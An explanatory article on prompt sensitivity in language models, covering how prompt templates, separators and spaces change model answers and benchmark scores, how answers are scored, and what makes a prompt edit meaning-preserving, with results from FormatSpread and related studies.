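# Prompt sensitivity and spurious features in language models

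## How a prompt becomes an answer and a score

A language model is a computer program that predicts what text comes after a given text, called the prompt. Chat assistants and coding tools run on such models, and the prompt is the main way a person tells them what to do. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output, or its score on a test, changes when someone changes the form of a prompt but not the task. The edit may be as small as a missing colon, an extra space or a synonym. A spurious feature is a property of the prompt that affects the output even though it should not affect the answer.

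Prompt sensitivity matters most to people who test models. They usually write one prompt, run several models on it and compare the scores, so if a score depends on the prompt's layout, the comparison does too. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that scores from equivalent layouts differed by as much as 87.6 percentage points on one task with LLaMA-2-70B, an open model of that year. Models have improved a lot since then, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) still found that the form of the prompt affected the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

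### From question to prompt

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers. Each question and its correct answer form an item. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used benchmark, has four-option questions from 57 fields. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses one of MMLU's chemistry items as an illustration. It asks in what form silicon most commonly occurs in nature, and the correct answer is D, oxide.

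To put an item to a model, a researcher inserts it into a prompt template: the fixed text and layout that stay the same from question to question. With the wording of the question slightly shortened, the result looks like this:

```
In which form does silicon most often occur in nature?
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
Answer:
```

The template supplies the line breaks, the letters with their full stops, the word "Answer" and the colon. Researchers use "format" to refer to the layout alone. Sclar and colleagues describe a format as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Answer", a separator such as the colon, and a slot for text. There are also separators between fields, such as the line breaks above.

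Two versions of this prompt can differ only in a separator. The colon format, shown above, ends right after the colon, while the colon-space format adds a space. The two look the same on paper, and *Mind the Gap* reports that both are in ordinary use, with published studies and common evaluation programs divided between them.

Many prompts also contain few-shot examples, which are solved examples of the task placed before the question. Sclar and colleagues write the full prompt as

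$$I \; c \; p(D_1) \; c \; p(D_2) \; c \; \dots \; c \; p(D_n) \; c \; p(D_{n+1}),$$

where $I$ is an instruction, $c$ is the spacing between parts, $p$ is the format, $D_1$ to $D_n$ are the solved examples, and $D_{n+1}$ is the question at hand with its answer left blank. MMLU testers usually give five examples. A prompt with none is zero-shot. Since every example goes through the same format, a change to the separator after "Answer" appears six times in a five-example prompt.

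Some models need the examples more than others. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a bare exam question with something other than a letter, as many real documents do. A few solved examples make a letter more likely. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and will often answer without examples. Its developers also supply a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message begins and ends. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models with the examples and the question together inside the user's message, much as a person would type them into a chat window.

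### From prompt to answer

A program called a tokenizer splits the finished prompt into tokens, which are often pieces of words and often include the preceding space. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is number 35 and "D" with a leading space is number 423. They are separate entries, so any connection the network makes between them has to come from training.

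The colon prompt ends with the tokens "Answer" and ":". The colon-space prompt adds one more token, a space. The correct continuation is therefore token 423 (" D") after the colon prompt and token 35 ("D") after the colon-space prompt. The completed line reads "Answer: D" in both cases.

The network takes in the whole sequence and computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

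$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The two prompts are different inputs, so they generally produce different probabilities, and the most probable option may differ too.

Suppose the network gave the following probabilities. The numbers are invented, and in the colon column each word or letter carries its leading space.

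| Next token | Colon format | Colon-space format |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To generate text, software picks one token at a time. Greedy choice takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens; at zero, sampling amounts to greedy choice. The software adds the chosen token to the prompt, runs the network again, and repeats until the answer is complete. Models that write out their reasoning before answering use the same loop but repeat it many more times.

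With greedy choice, the colon prompt yields "D". The colon-space prompt yields "The", and the answer might continue as "The most common form is the oxide." With random choice, answers to the same colon-space prompt would begin with "D" in about three runs out of ten and with "B" in about two. Many studies of prompt form use greedy choice because, with random choice, a changed answer could come from the edit or from the draw, and a single run is not enough to tell which.

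### Three ways to score the answer

A person who knows some chemistry would accept both "D" and "The most common form is the oxide" as correct, but automatic scoring needs a procedure to recognise this. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem: a correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Three scoring methods are common.

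In **probability ranking**, the researcher compares the probabilities of the listed options and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without using any generated text. In the invented table, D is more probable than A, B and C in both formats, so the model scores a point both times, even though "The" was the most probable token after the colon-space prompt. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a similar made-up case, in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three but the model would have generated "Zygote".

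Some tests rank the full text of each option instead of its letter. An option $y$ then consists of several tokens, and its score is the sum of their log-probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens of the option already in place:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so a longer option tends to get a lower total. A common correction divides the sum by $m$, the number of tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics questions with three options each, reports scores corrected this way.

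Ranking suits base models because it works even if a model does not follow instructions or keep to an output format, as NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* points out. It requires access to the probabilities, which many companies that sell access to their models do not provide. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives that as the reason HELM, a widely used testing program, switched from probabilities to generated letters. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses ranking for open models and generated text for closed ones. A single table of scores may therefore mix results from different procedures.

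**Answer matching** compares the generated text with the correct answer by a fixed rule. Sclar and colleagues require the output to begin with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and line breaks. If the expected answer is "D", the colon output passes and the colon-space output fails, even though it names the oxide. A looser rule could search the text for the word "oxide". For questions about stories, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured word overlap, so "Fifty years" got half credit against the reference "50 years". Rules for mathematics can be much more elaborate, and some use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal.

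*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses the term differently, to mean that a language model compares a free-form answer with the reference. This is a form of the next method.

**A model judge** is a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct. Hua and colleagues gave theirs the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response. They instructed it to ignore any explanation in the response, not to answer the question, and to return a verdict of match or no match with a short reason. A competent judge would accept both silicon answers. But the judge is also a prompted language model, so its verdicts can be wrong too.

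On the invented numbers, ranking and the judge mark the item right in both formats, while answer matching marks it right in one and wrong in the other. If the numbers were slightly different, so that B overtook both D and "The" in the colon-space column, the model's answer there would be wrong under all three methods, and all three would show a change. Researchers disagree about how much of the sensitivity in published results comes from scoring and how much from the model.

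### Accuracy and two kinds of sensitivity

Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. *Mind the Gap* reports accuracy for the two silicon formats. Llama 3.1 8B, tested zero-shot on MMLU with probability ranking, scored 63.93% when the prompt ended at the colon and 61.47% when it ended with the space. The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a set of equivalent formats, here 2.46 points. It can only stay the same or grow as researchers try more formats, so a spread from two formats is not comparable to one from 300. Hua and colleagues instead use the standard deviation of accuracy across templates, which depends less on the two extremes.

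Authors also differ in what they count as prompt sensitivity. Hua and colleagues define it as sensitivity to paraphrasing, whereas Su and colleagues include changes to punctuation, layout and the order of the examples. Two papers can report very different amounts of prompt sensitivity because they use different kinds of edits.

Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 benchmark items right in each of two formats, so the spread is zero. It might get 60 items right in both formats, 20 wrong in both, 10 right only with the colon, and 10 right only with the colon and space. Switching formats would then change 20 items between right and wrong, but the gains and losses would cancel out. Item-level sensitivity is how often the same item changes in this way.

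Romanou and colleagues turn this into a formula. They record a 1 or a 0 for every item under every version of the prompt and split the variance of those results into two parts. If $q_i$ is the share of versions under which item $i$ comes out right, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(q_i) + \operatorname{mean}\big(q_i(1-q_i)\big).$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}(q_i)$ reflects that some items are harder than others for the model. The other term is the variance associated with the prompt. An item adds nothing to it if the model always gets the item right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right half the time. In the example, the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.16 comes from the items and 0.05 from the prompt. Romanou and colleagues call the prompt's share of the total variance "brittleness", which here is about 24%. They ran each prompt only once,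 so the prompt's part may include random variation in the output, and they treat it as an upper bound.

Brittleness is a share of variance, so comparing it between models with different accuracy requires care. Suppose a stronger model gets 90 items right in both formats and changes on the other 10, five in each direction. Half as many items change as before, yet its brittleness is about 53%, because it gets no items wrong in both formats and so has little variance from other sources.

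A simpler measure is the share of questions that get the same verdict under every template. Hua and colleagues had people check a model's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 12 templates per question. The verdict was the same all 12 times for 73% of the questions.

All of these measures assume that the different prompts pose the same question. Few people would doubt this for a trailing space, but it is less clear for a synonym or a new order of options, so the first question is when two prompts mean the same thing. The second is why a model would treat them differently. The network receives different tokens, which makes a different answer possible but doesn't explain why the answer still depends on a space after training.

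## What makes a prompt change meaning-preserving

Researchers who measure prompt sensitivity use different criteria for when two prompts mean the same thing. The criteria give the same result for a space at the end of the silicon prompt, but different results for a misspelling or an opening line that tells the model to act as a chemistry teacher.

### Invariance under a set of edits

Let $f(x)$ be the answer a model gives to prompt $x$, and let $E$ be a set of edits that a researcher regards as harmless. An ideal model would give the same answer after any of them:

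$$f(e(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every edit } e \in E \text{ and every prompt } x.$$

Mathematicians call this property invariance. It needs a small repair for edits that rename the answers. If someone relabels the options from A–D to 1–4, the right answer to the silicon question goes from D to 4, and a model that kept answering D would be making a mistake. The condition then becomes

$$f(e(x)) = t_e(f(x)),$$

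where $t_e$ translates old labels into new ones. For an added space, $t_e$ changes nothing. For an edit that swaps the texts of options A and D, it turns D into A.

Whether a model counts as invariant depends on $E$, the set of edits considered. If $E$ contains only the edit that does nothing, every model that always picks the most probable token is invariant. No good model can be invariant if $E$ includes deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a metal?", because that changes the correct answer. Between these extremes, researchers choose which edits to include, and a larger $E$ gives a model more chances to fail.

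"The same answer" can also mean several things. Suppose a model answers B to the silicon question in one format and C in another. Both are wrong, so Romanou and colleagues, who record only whether an answer is right, would count no change. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) proposes an index of prompt sensitivity with a stricter standard, under which the probability of any given response should stay nearly the same. A model can therefore count as sensitive even when it writes identical text both times.

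A model can also be invariant for a bad reason. For example, a program that answers D to every question passes any test that only adds spaces to the prompt. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) therefore distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, in which the researcher makes the smallest edit that should change the correct answer and checks that the prediction changes too. Deleting "not" would make a good sensitivity test.

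### How researchers decide which edits count

Sclar and colleagues use the narrowest criterion. They wrote a grammar by hand, a set of rules for building prompt formats, and they treat two formats as equivalent if the same rules build both and the field labels are the same. For a single field with label $d$, separator $s$ and capitalisation $c$, the definition comes down to

$$(d_1, s_1, c_1) \sim (d_2, s_2, c_2) \iff d_1 = d_2.$$

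The separator and capitalisation do not affect equivalence, so "Answer: " and "ANSWER - " are equivalent, while "Answer: " and "Response: " are not. The markers in a list of options can also vary between numerals, capital or small letters, and Roman numerals, with either brackets or full stops.

Further rules keep the formats natural. If all the fields are on one line, for instance, no separator inside a field may contain a line break. Separators that match in the original format must change together. The instruction also changes to match the format, so if it mentions options A and B, it will mention I and II when the markers become Roman numerals.

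Sclar and colleagues checked that the grammar could produce the formats of more than 100 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. They could have let the grammar replace labels with synonyms, but left this out as a precaution. They assume that the remaining formats share a meaning because the grammar's rules are strict. This assumption is fairly safe for changes to separators and label capitalization.

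Romanou and colleagues instead define meaning preservation in terms of the task. An edit preserves meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. Without the second condition, replacing the silicon question with any other question whose answer is D would count as preserving meaning. They acknowledge that two such prompts may break into quite different tokens, but they consider this irrelevant to a user, who expects the same output from both.

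Romanou and colleagues also tested whether their edits preserved meaning, focusing on the four they thought most likely to fail: typos, deleting common small words, merging words and splitting words. They used GPT-5 with medium reasoning to judge 100 pairs of original and edited questions for each edit on each of six benchmarks. It found lost or altered information in five of the 2,400 pairs, giving a preservation rate of 99.8%. The failures involved words that carried the logic of a question. Splitting up "greater than" could change the comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" could leave the relation between two quantities unclear. They had already excluded equations from the typo edits for the same reason.

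Three human experts labelled a smaller sample of 35 pairs for each combination, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. The 99.8% figure may therefore be slightly too high. GPT-5 accepted almost every pair, so if the sample was typical, most of the disagreements must have been over pairs in which a person thought something was missing and GPT-5 did not. That would put the human figure closer to 94%, which is still high. The check also doesn't measure how easy the questions are to read. In the default setting, every word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, so a question may still be answerable but harder to read.

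Chatterjee and colleagues call two prompts "intent-aligned" if their writer designed them to elicit responses based on the same goal, intent or meaning, even if the wording or template differs or there are minor spelling errors. This definition is useful for open requests, such as a request for a short poem, where there is no single correct answer to hold fixed. But the writer's intent can't be observed directly in the text, so two researchers may disagree about whether an edit changed it and have no answer key to settle the disagreement.

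In practice, language models write many of the rewordings. Chatterjee and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 20 paraphrases of each prompt and assumed that these kept the original intent, so they relied on the model to preserve the meaning. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o and had three experts rate the results from 1 to 5, with some deliberately poor paraphrases mixed in to check that the raters used the whole scale. About 98% of the ratings for the paraphrases were 4 or 5. This suggests that their quality was high, although a good paraphrase can still lose a detail that the answer depends on.

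### The criteria applied to eight edits

The table applies the three explicit definitions to the same edits. Some of the verdicts are inferences from the definitions, because the papers do not address every case. A "no" in the grammar column means that the rules do not produce the edit, but the edit may still preserve the meaning. The table has no column for trusted paraphrases because those edits depend on what the model writes.

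| Edit | Grammar | Correct answer and information | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space added after a colon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Answer" becomes "ANSWER" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Option letters become numerals | Yes | Yes, with a new answer key | Yes |
| Two options swap places | No | Usually, with a new answer key | Yes |
| Typo in the question | No | Usually | Yes, if minor |
| "Please" added | No | Yes | Yes |
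| Persona added | No | Usually | Depends on the persona |
| Indent changed in Python code | No | Depends on the line | Arguable |

Changing the option labels from letters to numerals should count as meaning-preserving, although a literal reading of the second criterion excludes it because the correct answer is no longer "D". The content of that answer, "oxide", stays the same, so the answer key only needs to be updated with its new label.

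The grammar has no rule for swapping answer options, because it describes the layout around the text and the options are part of the text. The other two criteria count a swap as meaning-preserving as long as each option makes sense on its own. An option such as "both A and B" or "none of the above" no longer works if someone moves the options around it or puts it first.

**Typos.** The grammar doesn't change the question's words. Chatterjee and colleagues explicitly allow small errors, which usually don't change the answer. The two criteria conflict when a typo produces another real word. One extra letter turns "silicon" into "silicone", a synthetic material, and the question about its form in nature no longer makes sense. The writer still meant silicon, as a sensible reader would guess, so the prompt's intent is unchanged even though the information on the page has changed.

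Only the grammar excludes adding "please", because the grammar never adds words. This limits its coverage, since users do write "please" and a study that stays within the grammar cannot show how the word affects results.

Romanou and colleagues count adding a persona as a meaning-preserving edit. This seems reasonable when the persona is a chemistry teacher and the question has one right answer. But if the added line is "You are a student who often confuses oxides with sulfides," the writer may well want a wrong answer even though the chemistry hasn't changed, and a model that gives one may be following the request. A persona that doesn't change the meaning of a multiple-choice question can also completely change an open request, such as when a request for a poem becomes a request for a poem in a pirate's voice.

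**Indents.** Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together. Consider a prompt that asks what this program prints:

```
total = 0
for n in [1, 2, 3]:
    total = total + n
print(total)
```

The answer is 6. If someone indents the last line by four spaces, it becomes part of the loop, and the program prints 1, 3 and 6. Reducing the existing indent from four spaces to two would not change the output. So the same kind of edit can change what a program does on one line but not on another. It is unclear how the intent criterion applies when someone adds the indent by accident, because they meant to ask about the original program but asked about the indented one.

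### Implied meaning

An edit to a prompt can leave the correct answer unchanged and still tell a reader something new. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how this happens in conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be cooperative, which includes following the "maxim of manner": being brief, clear and orderly. When a speaker uses more words than necessary, listeners look for a reason.

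The wording of an exam question can also carry a hint. "Which of these is a metal?" and "Which of these would a textbook ordinarily class as a metal?" usually have the same answer, but the second may make a careful student suspect a trick and look for an exception. If a model's answer changes between the two, that alone doesn't show that the model responded to a meaningless difference in wording, because the longer version contains a hint that people respond to as well.

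This defence works much better for rewording than for layout. People don't use trailing spaces to convey meaning, so if one changes the model's answer, the change needs another explanation.

Changing capitalization sometimes preserves a prompt's meaning and sometimes doesn't. Capitals are decorative in a label such as "ANSWER", but in "Which of these is NOT a metal?" exam writers use them so that hurried readers won't miss the word. Putting "NOT" in lower case keeps the same answer but removes some of that help. Capitals can also distinguish one word or symbol from another, as in chemistry, where Co is cobalt and CO is carbon monoxide. Sclar and colleagues avoid these problems by changing capitals only in field labels.

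Some linguists and philosophers have long doubted that exact synonyms exist, because two words for the same thing nearly always differ in tone, in the regions where they are used, or in the words they usually appear with. "Big" and "large" are close in meaning, but only "big sister" means an older sister. A looser definition counts two words as synonyms for a given purpose if swapping them makes no difference to that purpose.

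Benchmark studies need only the relaxed view, one version of which requires that the correct answer stay the same. Under this view, no type of edit preserves meaning in every prompt. Replacing "sofa" with "couch" doesn't change the correct answer to a question about furniture prices, but it does change the answer to a question about how many letters the word has.

### Prompts that leave things open

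So far each question has had one correct answer. Many prompts don't specify what a correct answer would look like, and two reasonable wordings of such a prompt may leave different details unspecified.

The prompts "Is this review positive?" and "What is the sentiment of this review?" look like paraphrases, but the first calls for a yes or a no, while the second leaves room for "mixed". If a film review praises the acting and complains about the plot, a model that answers "no" to the first prompt and "mixed" to the second is arguably right both times. A scoring rule that accepts only "positive" or "negative" would reject both answers.

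Let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable answers to prompt $x$. If $A(x)$ has a single member and the edit does not change it, a model that is always right is also invariant. If $A(x)$ has several members, the model must also choose the same one every time to be invariant. An edit that changes $A(x)$, as the one to the film review does, should not be in $E$.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) argues that information missing from prompts explains a significant part of the sensitivity that earlier work attributed to models. The study compared minimal prompts with prompts that stated the task and listed the permitted labels, on three classification tasks and six models. The fuller prompts gave higher accuracy and less variation. With the minimal prompts, models often produced text with none of the expected labels. Solved examples in the prompt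 removed most of the sensitivity caused by the missing information, presumably because they show the model what an answer should look like.

Models can fill in gaps in a prompt, but unreliably. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of the prompts, and used automatic checks to see whether the outputs met them anyway. The outputs often did, but inconsistently, and performance on unstated requirements was more likely to get worse than on stated ones when a developer updated the model. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because the models had trouble following one long prompt that contained them all.

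If rewording a prompt changes the task, the experimenter has chosen the wrong edit. But two vague prompts that differ only by a space leave the same things unspecified. Their vagueness explains why several outputs would be acceptable, but not why the space should affect which one the model produces.

### Two senses of "spurious"

Writers on prompt sensitivity call separators and spaces spurious features, meaning they are irrelevant to the correct answer. Elsewhere in machine learning, "spurious" often has an overlapping but different sense, describing a feature that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not cause it.

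In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a toy example about restaurant reviews to show that a feature can help predict the correct answer in a dataset even when changing that feature doesn't change the answer. The percentages are adjustable, but suppose that 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. A program that looks only at the dish and guesses "positive" for pizza and "negative" for sushi will be right 80% of the time. Yet if someone changes "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious", the review is still positive.

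A word can also affect the correct label without being correlated with it. Suppose "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so are "delicious" and "disappointing". Then none of these words predicts a review's sentiment by itself, but changing "was delicious" to "wasn't delicious" flips the review from positive to negative. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can identify the harmful correlations from data alone, and that deciding which features shouldn't matter requires knowledge of the task.

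The separator in a benchmark prompt is spurious in the sense that it is irrelevant. Every item in a benchmark run uses the same template, so the separator cannot be correlated with the correct answers, even if it affects the model's answers.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, add a distinction that helps in choosing edits. A feature's probability of necessity is how likely the correct answer is to change if one replaces the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is how likely adding the feature is to produce that answer where it did not hold before. Both are low for the director's name in a film review. The word "not" often has a high probability of necessity but is not sufficient by itself, since its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers have called both features spurious, although readers need "not" to understand the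 sentence. A meaning-preserving edit should change only features with a low probability of necessity, which excludes the words "greater than" in a mathematics question.

Testing whether a model relies too heavily on a word like "not" is also harder than testing for a space, because the tester has to keep the word and change something else in the sentence so that the correct answer changes. Joshi and colleagues show that the choice of what to change can greatly affect the score. They tested RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, on pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first. It got 56.2% right on one set of such pairs and 93.6% on another. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in the model's training data, so the low score may reflect those constructions as much as any reliance on shared words.

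For irrelevant features, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the formal version of the ideal. Let $Z$ be something that should not affect the prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and nothing else had changed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z',$$

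apart from cases with zero probability. "Counterfactual" refers to the version of the text that nobody wrote. A customer leaves one review of a pair of shoes, and there is no second copy showing what the same customer would have written in a worse mood. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for statistical traces that an invariant predictor would leave in ordinary data. The traces depend on what causes what. If a film's star rating shapes the text of its review, the predictions of an invariant program should be independent of $Z$ among reviews with the same rating. If instead the text causes the outcome, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and $Z$ and the votes merely share a common cause, the predictions should be independent of $Z$ overall.

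Prompt formats are an unusually easy case because, if $Z$ is the separator, a researcher can put the same item through two templates and observe both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ directly. Paraphrases are harder because, when the words differ, one cannot guarantee that nothing else has changed. The mathematics also does not determine which features belong in $Z$. Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst, who makes it for a particular application. A film's genre, for example, may be a fair clue to the reviewer's opinion in one application and an unfair one in another.

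Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well until they moved the shapes around, and then its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned the accidental correlation between position and label. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, since either rule fitted them perfectly.

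Sensitivity to a space is not necessarily a shortcut in this sense, because a shortcut raises a network's score on familiar data, and a space that is the same in every prompt cannot do that. The space is more like what Geirhos and colleagues call an uninformative feature, such as the presence of a white pixel when both stars and moons contain white pixels. The order of the options, however, can create a shortcut. If the correct answer was third more often than chance in the exams a model trained on, a preference for C would raise its score on similar exams, and swapping the options would reveal that preference.

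## Separators, spaces and capital letters

Sclar and colleagues (ICLR 2024) built a tool called FormatSpread to measure how much separators, spaces and capitals matter. It generates equivalent formats from their grammar and searches for the ones in which a model scores highest and lowest. They tested models from 2022 and 2023, so their numbers are out of date, but the method and the definition of spread are still in use.

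### The parts of the grammar

The grammar can vary six parts of a format:

| Part of the format | Some permitted values |
|---|---|
| Separator between a label and its text | colon, double colon, dash, line break, tab |
| Separator between fields | space, comma, semicolon and line break, "&lt;sep&gt;" |
| Capitals in labels | as written, Title Case, UPPER CASE, lower case |
| Numbering of options | 1, A, a, I, i |
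| Brackets or stops around the number | (A), A., A), [A] |
| Gap between a word such as "Option" and its number | none, one space, two spaces, tab |

Even a format with only a passage and an answer would have 400 versions if there were ten separators for each of the first two rows and four ways to use capitals. The restrictions on unnatural combinations remove some of these.

Sclar and colleagues took most of the values from formats that people had written, but a few, such as the double colon, are unusual. Some combinations also look odd when the text has its own punctuation, such as when a passage ends in a full stop and the format adds a semicolon. They found such cases in under 20% of a sample they inspected by hand, and report large spreads with and without them.

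### Searching for the best and worst formats

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items takes 320,000 answers for one model and one task. FormatSpread avoids most of that work by treating the search as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and its payout is the model's accuracy with that format.

The search uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible accuracy of each format and updates it as results come in. The distribution is a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1:

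$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + S_i,\; \beta + N_i - S_i),$$

where $N_i$ is the number of items tried so far with format $i$ and $S_i$ is the number the model got right. The search runs as follows.

1. Every format starts with the same guess, based on the accuracy $x$ of the task's original format. Sclar and colleagues set $\beta = 5$ and $\alpha = 5x/(1-x)$, with a minimum of 1.1 for $\alpha$. If the original format scored 60%, then $\alpha = 7.5$ and the average of the distribution is $7.5/12.5$, or 60%.
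2. The program draws one random number from each format's distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It runs the model with that format on a small batch of new items and updates the counts. If the model gets 14 out of 20 right, the distribution becomes Beta(21.5, 11), with an average of about 66%.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used half its budget.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format, now picking the lowest draw each time. It keeps the counts from the first half, so it already has a good idea of where to look.

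A format that has done badly over many items rarely produces the highest draw, so the program seldom tests it again. A format with few results has a wide distribution, so it can still produce the highest draw and be tested further.

This method used 51,200 answers instead of 320,000 and found formats whose spread was, on average, within 1 point of the true value. Dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats gave a spread within 4 points of the true value. Another bandit method, which picks the format with the most optimistic plausible estimate, was off by 11 points.

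### How large the spreads were

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 classification. They tested LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. They kept the few-shot examples and their order the same, so that only the format changed.

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. In a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every LLaMA-2 setting. Chance can produce some spread even when all the formats are equally good on average. If switching between any two of the ten formats changed whether the model's answer was correct on a random 20% of 1,000 items, the expected spread would be about 3 points. The observed median is more than twice that, and the largest spreads, over 70 points, are far too big to be due to chance.

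They then searched 320 formats with two of the more expensive models, using one solved example for LLaMA-2-70B:

| Spread across 320 formats, in points | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Most sensitive quarter of tasks, at least | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Largest | 87.6 | 56.2 |

Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA-2-70B by probability ranking and GPT-3.5 by answer matching, because they lacked full probabilities for GPT-3.5. This difference in method probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller spreads, since the spreads of their open models got larger under answer matching, with medians of 12 to 28 points even with only ten formats.

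More few-shot examples didn't solve the problem. With five examples, a quarter of the tasks still had spreads of at least 31 points on LLaMA-2-70B. Larger models and instruction tuning didn't remove it either.

These spreads can change which model appears to be better. For cases where one model beat another by at least 2 points in one format, Sclar and colleagues checked how often the other model won by at least 2 points in a different format. This happened 14.1% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% of the time for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. In 76% of the reversals between the two LLaMA-2 models in the first pair, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who had tried only one of the formats would have had no sign that the ranking could reverse.

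Choosing a format known to be good wouldn't fix this, because formats that suit one model don't reliably suit another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B 57.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was 61.1% for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which share most of their training. Some of the compared formats must have had nearly equal accuracy, so their order was partly noise. This pulls the figures towards 50%, but they still give little support for using one format for every model.

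Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores across formats when comparing models. They see no problem with using a single format if someone building a product has found one that works.

### task280: from 4.3% to 82.6%

The most striking example is a task numbered task280. The model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. These are the four domains of the dataset that Nadeem (2021), in *StereoSet*, presents for measuring stereotypes in language models. LLaMA-2-7B, given one solved example, got 4.3% of the items right in this format:

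```
passage:<text>
 answer:<text>
```

With the colons replaced by spaces, it got 82.6%.

The score of 4.3% is too low to come from random guessing. Guessing among four labels gives 25% on average, whether or not the labels are equally common, and the margin of error on 1,000 items is only a few points. A model that always gives the same label scores that label's share of the items, which would also be 25% if the four classes were the same size.

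The two main remaining explanations are that the model nearly always chose a label that is rare in the data, or that it systematically mixed up the labels, for instance by answering "race" for passages about gender. The first is simpler. If about 4% of the passages concerned religion, a model that always answered "religion" would score about 4%. LLaMA-2-70B's worst format on this task also scored 4%, as we would expect if both models kept choosing the same rare label. Knowing how often the model chose each label would settle the question, but Sclar and colleagues don't report this.

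A fixed preference like this doesn't require the model to misunderstand the passage. Let $s_k(x)$ be the support that passage $x$ gives to label $k$, and let $b_k$ be a bonus that the format gives to that label regardless of the passage. Ranking then picks the label with the highest

$$s_k(x) + b_k.$$

If the bonus for "religion" is larger than any difference in support, the model always answers "religion", even though the right answer still has the most support. Researchers can sometimes estimate such a bonus and subtract it.

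Under answer matching, however, the colons had the opposite effect, and the model scored 61.2% with them and 33.2% without. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking result, because if a model writes "race" as the most probable continuation, ranking should normally pick "race" too. The ranked labels probably differed slightly from what the model would have written, perhaps in a capital letter or a leading space, which answer matching ignores. If so, the 4.3% reflects how the model rates an unnatural spelling of each label, and does not show that the model fails at this task when there are colons.

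GPT-3.5 had little trouble with the task. Its best and worst of 320 formats scored 85% and 80%.
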